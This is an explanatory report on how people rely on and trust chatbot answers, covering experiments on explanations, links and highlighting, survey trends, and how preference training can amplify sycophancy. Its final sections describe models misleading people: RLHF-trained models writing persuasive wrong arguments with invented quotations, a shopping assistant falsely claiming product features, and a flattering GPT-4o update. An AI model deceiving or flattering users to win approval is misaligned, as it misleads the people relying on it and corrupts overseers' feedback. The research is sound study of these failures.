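Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how each affects users' reliance on right answers and on wrong ones. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

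| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the values.

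Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers do not report that difference as significant. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This is a better result than the experiments on trust ratings might suggest, because links in those experiments slightly increased trust whatever they led to.

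The quality of the links probably explains much of it. The researchers checked that all the pages were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate even when they accompanied a wrong answer, so someone who opened one could often discover the mistake. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. That difference may simply reflect more careful people opening more links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Commercial chatbots often cite pages that don't mention the claim, so opening those pages wouldn't reveal an error.

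Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

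Participants did not give the highest ratings to the display that best helped them reject wrong answers. For wrong answers, they rated Theta's justification 5.5 out of 7 when it gave only an explanation and 3.9 when it gave only links.

In a newer experiment, Palod and colleagues also found that one-sided explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers. Participants judged answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, to exam problems that they mostly couldn't solve. The experiment compared the bare answer with four kinds of explanation, including the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer.

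| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did, which contradicts their conclusion that only the arguments helped. People accepted fewer wrong answers when shown the arguments and more right answers when shown the trace. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, and both displays led to 60.4% correct decisions. If the model were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, the trace would lead to about 69%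 correct decisions and the arguments to about 65%. The arguments would still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Only 25 people saw each display, so differences of a few points mean little. Their opinions of the displays varied more. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided arguments 72.4% and the trace 56.5%.

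An explanation may help most when it makes an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies (731 people in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Following a long physics derivation may be almost as hard as producing it, while comparing 213 million with 430 million takes a few seconds.

### Telling people what an answer is based on

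A developer may not know whether an answer is true but can usually tell whether the system based it on retrieved documents. Łajewska and Balog tested whether giving people this information helps. In each of 300 comparisons, one answer drew on relevant passages and covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect or came from the model's training and had no source. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with explanations and could change their choice.

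Users chose the better answer in 84 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Explanations that linked individual statements to sources accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages for 23, and notes on missing aspects of the topic for 19. These counts are too close to rank the three types of explanation.

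The explanations were truthful and openly described the weaker answer's fault. One read in part, "The response has no traceable origin". People still failed to choose the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons, though they could also say they trusted both equally. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons because they completed every task. Everyone also judged each pair first without explanations, so part of the change could come from seeing the pair twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The result is still encouraging, because a retrieval system can record which passages it used, and a notice based on that record could be highly accurate. However, the notice would only show where an answer came from, and an answer without a source can be right.

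### Highlighting doubtful passages

One of the young Americans Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the less reliable parts of an answer in bold. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. They had GPT-5 write documents about fictional companies and then answers based on those documents, with errors planted in some of the answers. GPT-5 then compared each sentence of the answers with the documents and marked the doubtful ones. Twelve people used the answers to complete quizzes and could open the documents at any time.

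| | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting raised scores significantly. The differences between them could be due to chance, so there is no evidence from this experiment that the explanations raised scores further. Participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, with the written explanations ranked highest. They also opened the documents less often with the explanations than with the two colours alone, about 9 times in 20 tasks instead of 12, though the evidence for this is weak. Some said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately.

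Quiz scores don't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong statements, so we can't tell how well participants distinguished the two. The experiment had twelve participants, too few to show how the public would react, and they included employees of the researchers' own organisation. Its strength is that each participant completed 80 tasks.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had less success with a different kind of highlighting. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

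On the logic questions, highlighting made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also seemed less likely to follow right advice, and the balance between the two did not improve significantly. People also thought less of the advice when it was highlighted. The two experiments differ in many ways, but what the highlights meant may matter most. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, a highlight meant that a sentence had failed a comparison with documents, which the reader could then open. In Bo and colleagues', it meant that the model might have chosen another word. A model can have several likely wordings for the same fact, so a highlight did not necessarily mark a doubtful claim, and participants had no source to check.

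On the logic questions, a fixed reminder to verify the advice did better than the highlighting and was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. It had no such effect on the jar task. Because there were only two logic questions, the result is weak evidence for disclaimers, and Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent effect from them.

### Making people think before they accept

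Other aids, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people before they accept an answer, without giving them new information about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The system showed its planned steps and a draft based on them. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would change if a key step were different, and others did both. A control group did neither.

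The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions did not work better and may have worked worse. Yet participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so a developer who chose by asking users would again have picked the less effective kind.

Aids that help users accept fewer wrong answers can also lead them to reject right ones. Bo and colleagues gave one group GPT-4o's reasoning without its conclusion, so participants had to work out the answer themselves. They were better at ignoring bad advice on questions about jars, but by one measure they also ignored more good advice, and they needed significantly more time.

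Interruptions can also irritate people. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants often found the methods that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies have found that forcing people to think makes them more inclined to defer to a machine. The form of the interruption seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which presenting an assessment as a question improved discernment more than giving an explanation.

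### Inaccurate signals

Readers who follow a signal will also follow it when it is wrong. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately reversed the highlighting for half of the tasks. Participants answered 78.6% of the quiz questions correctly in those tasks and 90.0% in the others. The two sets used different questions, and this round always came last, so the reversed highlighting may not account for the whole difference. But the result is consistent with Warren and colleagues' finding that confidence labels changed people's ratings even though the labels had no connection to accuracy.

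GPT-5's highlighting was unusually accurate in the main experiment. It marked all 104 sentences with planted errors and wrongly marked only 19 of 501 correct ones. But GPT-5 had also written the documents and answers, and errors planted on purpose may be easier to find than those a model makes by accident.

If errors were rare, most of a detector's warnings would be false alarms, as would most of a user's doubts about a very accurate chatbot. In the experiment, about one sentence in six was wrong, and 85% of the highlights marked a real error. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 were wrong, the same detector would mark all 10 along with about 38 correct ones. Users might then learn to ignore the highlights. *Who Does What?* notes that doctors do this with frequent alerts. A developer could set the detector to mark fewer sentences, but it would then miss some errors.

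Highlighting uncertain passages may make the errors it misses more dangerous. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts. Many such methods depend on whether a model gives the same answer each time, and they work worst when it confidently repeats a false claim. A reader who checks only the highlighted passages would miss that claim.

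Highlights that mark *support* for an answer can mislead in the same way. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts an answer uses, and acknowledges that the highlights may persuade people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had another model rate its confidence in each highlight. That model gave high ratings to 79.2% of the highlights in right answers, but also to 73.0% of those in wrong ones.

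## Has trust grown as models have become more reliable?

Americans' trust in AI search summaries rose slightly between August 2025 and August 2026, while their trust in AI in general fell. Both findings come from surveys that used the same question each time, which makes them better evidence of a trend than a comparison of different surveys would be. Neither survey measured whether the answers people received had become more accurate.

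### Two American trends

The polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. It repeated the survey a year later, and Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026) reprints the new results. The company Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) combines the company's results for ten AI brands. Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

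| US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in AI search summaries, among people who have seen them (Pew) | 53% (August 2025) | 58% (August 2026) |
| Trust AI "a lot" or "some" (Morning Consult) | 44% (August 2025) | 37% (May 2026) |
| Do not trust AI at all (Morning Consult) | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |
| Average net trust in ten AI brands (Morning Consult) | 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |

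Almost all of the increase Pew found was in moderate trust. Only 7% of people who had seen the summaries trusted them a lot in 2026, compared with 6% the year before. The share who found them extremely or very useful rose from 20% to 25%.

More people had seen the summaries by 2026, so the trust figures from the two surveys cover slightly different groups. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults saw them often, up from 45% in 2025. Including adults who saw them sometimes or rarely, the share rose from about 74% to 83%. If trust among the original 74% had stayed at 53%, nearly all of the newcomers would have had to trust the summaries for the overall figure to reach 58%. That is unlikely, so some people who already knew the summaries probably came to trust them more. This could have happened because the summaries improved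 or because people got used to them.

Morning Consult's brand figures show either a rise or a fall in trust, depending on the starting date. Average net trust was lower in April 2026 than at its October 2025 peak, but higher than in January 2025, when it was only about 6. Chatbot use grew throughout, from 31% of Americans in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

The two organisations also asked about different things. A person can trust a search summary about a film's running time and still doubt that the company behind it will do the right thing. Laughlin notes that the October turn coincided with news of layoffs that large technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast, and that young adults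 in particular have become more concerned about its effects on education and the environment. Making models more factually accurate would do little to relieve these worries.

### High and low levels of trust

Other surveys put trust anywhere from 20% to 76%, but arranging them by date does not reliably show a trend. In the summer of 2025, the Reuters Institute found that 50% of people who had seen AI search answers trusted them. A year later, it surveyed nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that trust stood at 75% among people who had asked an AI factual questions and 76% among those who had asked for advice.

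The 25-point difference probably overstates any rise in trust, because the two figures cover different groups. The first covers everyone who had recently seen an AI answer in a search engine, whether or not they wanted one. The second covers people who had chosen to ask an AI a factual question, which people who distrust the answers have little reason to do.

Two surveys from the same institute in the same year can differ almost as much. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it, but in the institute's *Digital News Report*, also from 2026, the figure for active users was 44%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news, it was 20%, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. If the active users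 are the 10% who get news from a chatbot every week, about 17% of the other respondents trust these answers. The surveys covered different countries and may have worded the question differently.

The Reuters Institute found in mid-2025 that only 20% of people in Britain trusted ChatGPT, and a larger share distrusted it. Six months later, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 UK adults how much they trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters and 71% for public services. Personal relationships was the only topic where the share was below half, at 38%. On most topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than newspapers and television.

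Much of the difference from the earlier 20% comes from the method. The Reuters Institute let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted ChatGPT, that they didn't know, or that they had never heard of it. Enock and Margetts used a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", so people without a strong view had to choose between trust and distrust. They also asked about information on a topic rather than a named product.

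Enock and Margetts's sample also overrepresented regular chatbot users. They recruited through Prolific, whose members are comfortable online, and about 68% of participants used a chatbot at least weekly. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that puts weekly use at 35% of the public. Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, with odds 3.3 to 4.5 times as high as for other people, depending on the topic. If, hypothetically, 77% of regular users and 45% of everyone else trusted chatbots on health, that would fit a fourfold difference in odds and produce the survey's overall figure of 67%. With regular users at 35% of the population, the same rates would give about 56%.

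### Use without much trust

Use and trust may be linked because people who try a chatbot find it better than they expected, or because people who already trust it use it more. Both could be true, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Growing use is weak evidence of growing trust. In the six countries the Reuters Institute has surveyed every year, weekly use of AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. When Simon and his colleagues asked people why they used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and 56% liked being able to ask in ordinary language and follow up. Only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. A chatbot could therefore gain many users by becoming faster, even if it became no more accurate.

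Necessity may also affect trust, separately from reliability. The research organisation NORC surveyed Americans about AI and health information in two successive years. Its *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases in use among first-time users and people aged 45 and over, and slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. People who can't easily see a doctor have fewer alternatives to a chatbot.

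The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey included a true-or-false test of AI literacy. Among people equally aware of AI products, those who scored higher used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the survey. If so, teaching people about chatbots could lower trust even as the chatbots improve, which might be a sensible correction.

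### What "more reliable" means for a model

Models have become more capable since the first of these surveys, but a more capable model doesn't always give fewer wrong answers. It may answer more questions correctly and still guess instead of declining to answer, as o4-mini did in Kalai and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5-mini.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm ran some models at higher effort settings than others, so small differences mean little, but the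 gap between 4% and 59% is large for leading models released within a few months of each other.

These rates give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each face 100 hard questions. The first answers 60 correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, which gives about 24 wrong answers and 16 responses of "I don't know." The second answers only 45 correctly but guesses wrong on just 4% of the rest, which gives about 2 wrong answers and 53 responses of "I don't know."

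| | Guesses often | Rarely guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 53 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 71% | 96% |

The first model is more accurate by the usual scoring, but the second model's answers are much safer to believe. A user who wants help with every question might prefer the first and call the second useless. If a developer replaces one with the other, whether users should trust the new model more depends on whether trust means expecting to get an answer or expecting the answer to be true.

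Reliability also includes consistency, which a user can't judge from a single good answer. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, the best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but only about 86% when they had to be right every time. Someone who asks a question once is likely to get a right answer and be impressed, while someone who asks it again a week later in slightly different words may get a wrong one. These two people would reasonably form different opinions of the same model, though neither would have learned much about its average performance.

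It is harder to find a trend in tests of the answers people get in everyday use. The broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in 31% of news answers, but that figure describes a single point in time. The citation audits and the tests of legal tools used different questions and standards from year to year. Some faults may not be shrinking. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently better at giving more weight to reliable websites. A fair comparison with Pew's trust figures would require scoring the same kinds of search summaries by the same rules each August.

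### Trust in brands

If trust followed reliability, it might show in people's opinions of different AI companies, since the companies' models differ so much. Laughlin gives Americans' opinions of AI brands in March and April 2026. Many people have no opinion of a brand, so the table also gives the share who trust it among those with an opinion. Changes in net trust are from April 2025 to April 2026.

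| | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% | −0.6 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% | −5.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% | −5.0 |

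As many Americans trust Meta AI as trust Gemini, but twice as many distrust Meta AI. About half as many trust Anthropic as trust OpenAI, mainly because most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. The Reuters Institute also found low familiarity in the six countries it surveyed in 2025, where 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 3% trusted Claude, but 93% had never heard of Claude. Ranking brands by the share of the public who trust them therefore largely ranks them by how well known they are.

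Even among people with an opinion, trust is only loosely connected to measured reliability. In Seo and colleagues' audit of citations, Anthropic's models were the least likely to misrepresent the pages they cited, followed by Perplexity's and then OpenAI's GPT-5. The three brands rank in the same order on trust, but with only three brands, that could be chance. The changes in trust over the year also don't fit the pattern, since Perplexity lost more trust than OpenAI. And Anthropic did worse than OpenAI on another part of the audit, because Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources more often.

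Gemini's gain is just as hard to interpret. Google's models had the lowest guessing rates in Artificial Analysis's tests, but those tests came out at least five months after the trust figures and covered newer models. Google's reputation is another possible explanation. Google Search is the most trusted of all the brands Morning Consult tracks in Japan, and Laughlin credits it with giving Gemini an advantage there that other AI brands lack.

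Trust in a brand must depend partly on something other than the answers its models give. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust score of 18, while its maker, OpenAI, scored about 9, even though the same models are behind both names. People may think of a useful product when they hear "ChatGPT" and of lawsuits, executives and layoffs when they hear "OpenAI".

Trust varies even more between countries. Net trust in ChatGPT was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 21 in Japan, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 8 in Brazil, but fell by 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia. Models may have improved more in Indonesian than in English, where they were already better. But a difference in language can't explain why trust rose by 4.6 points in Britain while it fell in Australia.

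Among American Democrats, average net trust in the ten AI brands fell from above 12 to 7.4 between October 2025 and April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. The two groups probably reacted differently to the same companies and news. They may use chatbots for somewhat different things, but it is hard to believe that the models became less reliable for Democrats alone.

### Better models and worse experiences

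Users' own experience should affect their trust more than headlines do, at least among people who use a chatbot every day. But someone's experience can get worse while the model improves, if they start asking it harder questions. Suppose a person asks 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for a total of 86 right answers. A better model raises those rates to 96% and 70%, and the person now trusts it with 50 hard questions out of 100. It gets 83 right, so the user sees more errors even though the model has improved on both kinds of question.

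People seem to be giving AI more varied work. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, the share of people who had used AI in the past week to answer factual questions rose from 6% in 2024 to 18% in 2026, and the share who had asked it for advice rose from 6% to 20%. Much of that growth comes from there being more users. Neither the surveys nor the tests measure whether each person's questions have become harder, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

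People who remember how many errors they have seen, rather than how often errors occur, would also lose trust as they used a chatbot more. Someone who goes from asking ten questions a week with a 10% error rate to asking forty with a 5% error rate gets, on average, two wrong answers a week instead of one. The share of people who use AI daily in the Reuters Institute's six countries rose from 16% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten, so many people have had more chances to see an error even if each answer is less likely to contain one. Warren and colleagues found that learning an answer was wrong lowers people's trust much more than a right answer raises it.

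Users probably miss most errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure reflects the errors people believe they have found. Some respondents will have missed real errors, and others will have mistaken a correct but unwelcome report for a false one. If later models make subtler mistakes, the share could fall even if the news is no more accurate.

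Improvements are also easy to miss. Morning Consult gave people a list of positive statements about US AI companies, and only 21% agreed that their products "keep getting better", though many of the rest may have had no view. Few people read test results, and a user who asked a chatbot similar questions in 2024 and 2026 would have seen fluent answers both times. The later answer might be more accurate only in a detail the user never checked, such as a date. In the Which? survey, users explaining why they had started using a chatbot mentioned its fame more often than the quality of its results.

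### After meeting an error

Ryser and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users about how hallucinations had affected their trust. Nearly half (49%) reported no change, 20% reported a small decrease, and 31% reported a significant loss. Some of the 49% may never have noticed a hallucination, since a third of the users had not encountered one or weren't sure. Others had little trust to lose because they had expected errors from the start. One wrote, "I was very skeptical from the beginning."

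Some people lost trust in ChatGPT while taking the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. At least two participants had apparently not known that ChatGPT could make things up. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The other had used it to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop altogether. ChatGPT was no less reliable than before, but they now knew about an existing flaw, so their lower trust probably matched its reliability better.

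Loss of trust did not always change behaviour. One participant had gone back to ordinary web searches and another now used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool, but a third, who had become suspicious, wrote, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less". Many adjusted by checking more. 38% said they always verified its answers, 51% selectively, and 11% never. The 38% is hard to believe given that only 1.4% of Warren and colleagues' respondents said they always checked, though the samples differed. Some participants contradicted themselves, claiming to verify everything and then admitting that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

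Ryser and colleagues surveyed people once, in December 2024 and January 2025, and recruited them through a university, LinkedIn and email. Participants had to remember what they had thought before they saw an error. The survey therefore can't show how long a loss of trust lasts, or whether a run of correct answers reverses it. These questions matter more now that errors are rarer, because someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 has had no reason to find out that its successor is better.

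### Isolating the effect of better models

None of these surveys isolates the effect of better models on trust. Models improved between any two of them, but companies also changed their products, newspapers reported scandals, new people started using AI, and existing users gave it different tasks. Some of these changes would have affected trust even if the models had stayed the same, and a fall caused by bad news could hide a rise caused by better answers.

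A developer could fairly easily separate the effect of the models on trust from that of news coverage. It would give a random half of its users a newer model and the rest the older one, with the same name and display, and ask both groups every month how much they trusted the answers. Both groups would see the same headlines, so any lasting difference in trust would come from the models. The developer would also need to check a sample of each group's answers, because users with the newer model might begin to ask harder questions, and record which answers people accepted. Otherwise it might find that trust had risen without knowing whether users were believing more correct answers or accepting more answers regardless of accuracy.

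## What happens when models are trained on the answers people prefer?

Developers collect people's opinions of answers partly to train the next model. If people favour a confident tone, later answers may become more confident whether or not they become more accurate. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
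2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to how often people would choose one answer over the other, as in the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks chatbots.
3. The chatbot writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

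None of these steps includes fact-checking. The reward model learns whatever features help predict raters' votes, so an error that raters overlook does not lower an answer's score.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose people compare a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one and choose the wrong one in 55% of pairs. The reward model would then score the wrong answer about 0.2 higher, which is the logarithm of 55/45. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of the third step:

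$$\text{new share of an answer}\;\propto\;\text{old share}\times e^{\beta r}$$

Here *r* is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores. Although raters were almost evenly split between the two answers, training can make the chatbot give the wrong one much more often. If it originally gave the two equally often, the wrong one's share becomes 55% when β is 1, 73% when β is 5 and 88% when β is 10.

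A developer can also leave the chatbot as it is, have it write several drafts and show the one with the highest score. With four drafts, there is a 94% chance that at least one is the confident wrong answer, and users would see that answer even if it scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

Current reward models favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard ranking, on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged.

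Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set of drafts made agreement more common. On the remaining questions, which were the majority, it made correction more common.

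Raters do catch many errors, and this is why preference training can improve a model too. Suppose a chatbot's answers are of three kinds. Raters choose a subtle, confident error over a hedged right answer 55% of the time, as before, but an obvious error only 5% of the time. The same formula gives these shares:

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but hedged | 60% | 70% | 52% | 29% |
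| Subtly wrong and confident | 20% | 29% | 48% | 71% |
| Obviously wrong | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Light training makes this chatbot more accurate by removing the obvious errors. Once those are gone, training only reinforces the raters' slight preference for confidence, and the chatbot eventually becomes less accurate than it was at the start. Raters would not notice the decline, and would choose successive versions over the original 59%, 60% and then 61% of the time. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows how a chatbot can keep gaining votes after its accuracy has begun to fall.

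### Wrong answers that win approval

In an early experiment with human judges, training raised the judges' approval of models' answers but not the answers' accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs.

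Training on the story questions used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. These stood in for human judges because people in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

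| | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. On the stories, approval of wrong answers rose much more than approval overall, so people probably also approved fewer right answers. When the reward was based on judged arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than guessing.

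The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the faults that people look for. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end up supporting the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some included convincing but invented quotations and statistics. One faulty program failed almost three quarters of the full set of tests, but it passed all four tests its judge wrote, and the judge was 100% confident in it.

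*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports serious problems with this experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could not have identified it, so the training could reward little except persuasive argument.

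Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with the newer Llama 3.1 and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human judgements or the other two cases. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The original researchers defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that shortened texts are common in training software, and that people with little time can't check a long document either.

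The original result is therefore good evidence about training in which nobody can check the answers, but poor evidence about training in which the model and its raters have the facts. Unfortunately, training without a way to check the answers is common. Someone choosing between two answers about an unfamiliar drug dose is much like a reward model that has not seen the story. When Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

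### When only the model has the facts

In a later experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Machine Bullshit*) set up an imaginary shop in which a customer asks for a product with a certain feature, such as a phone with 5G. The customer can see only prices, while the assistant also has a list of features. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

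| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal belief about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. These probabilities still largely reflected the information the model had, even though its claims to the customer no longer did.

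A language model classified the claims. The customers couldn't detect false claims before giving their ratings, which is close to the worst case for this kind of training. Commercial developers combine many reward signals, so these rates don't estimate how often a shopping assistant on sale today would mislead a customer. They do show that giving a model the right data is not enough to prevent false claims if the model is rewarded for pleasing customers.

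Training models to have a pleasant manner can also make them less accurate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models to be warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on important tasks, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

### The GPT-4o update

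In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

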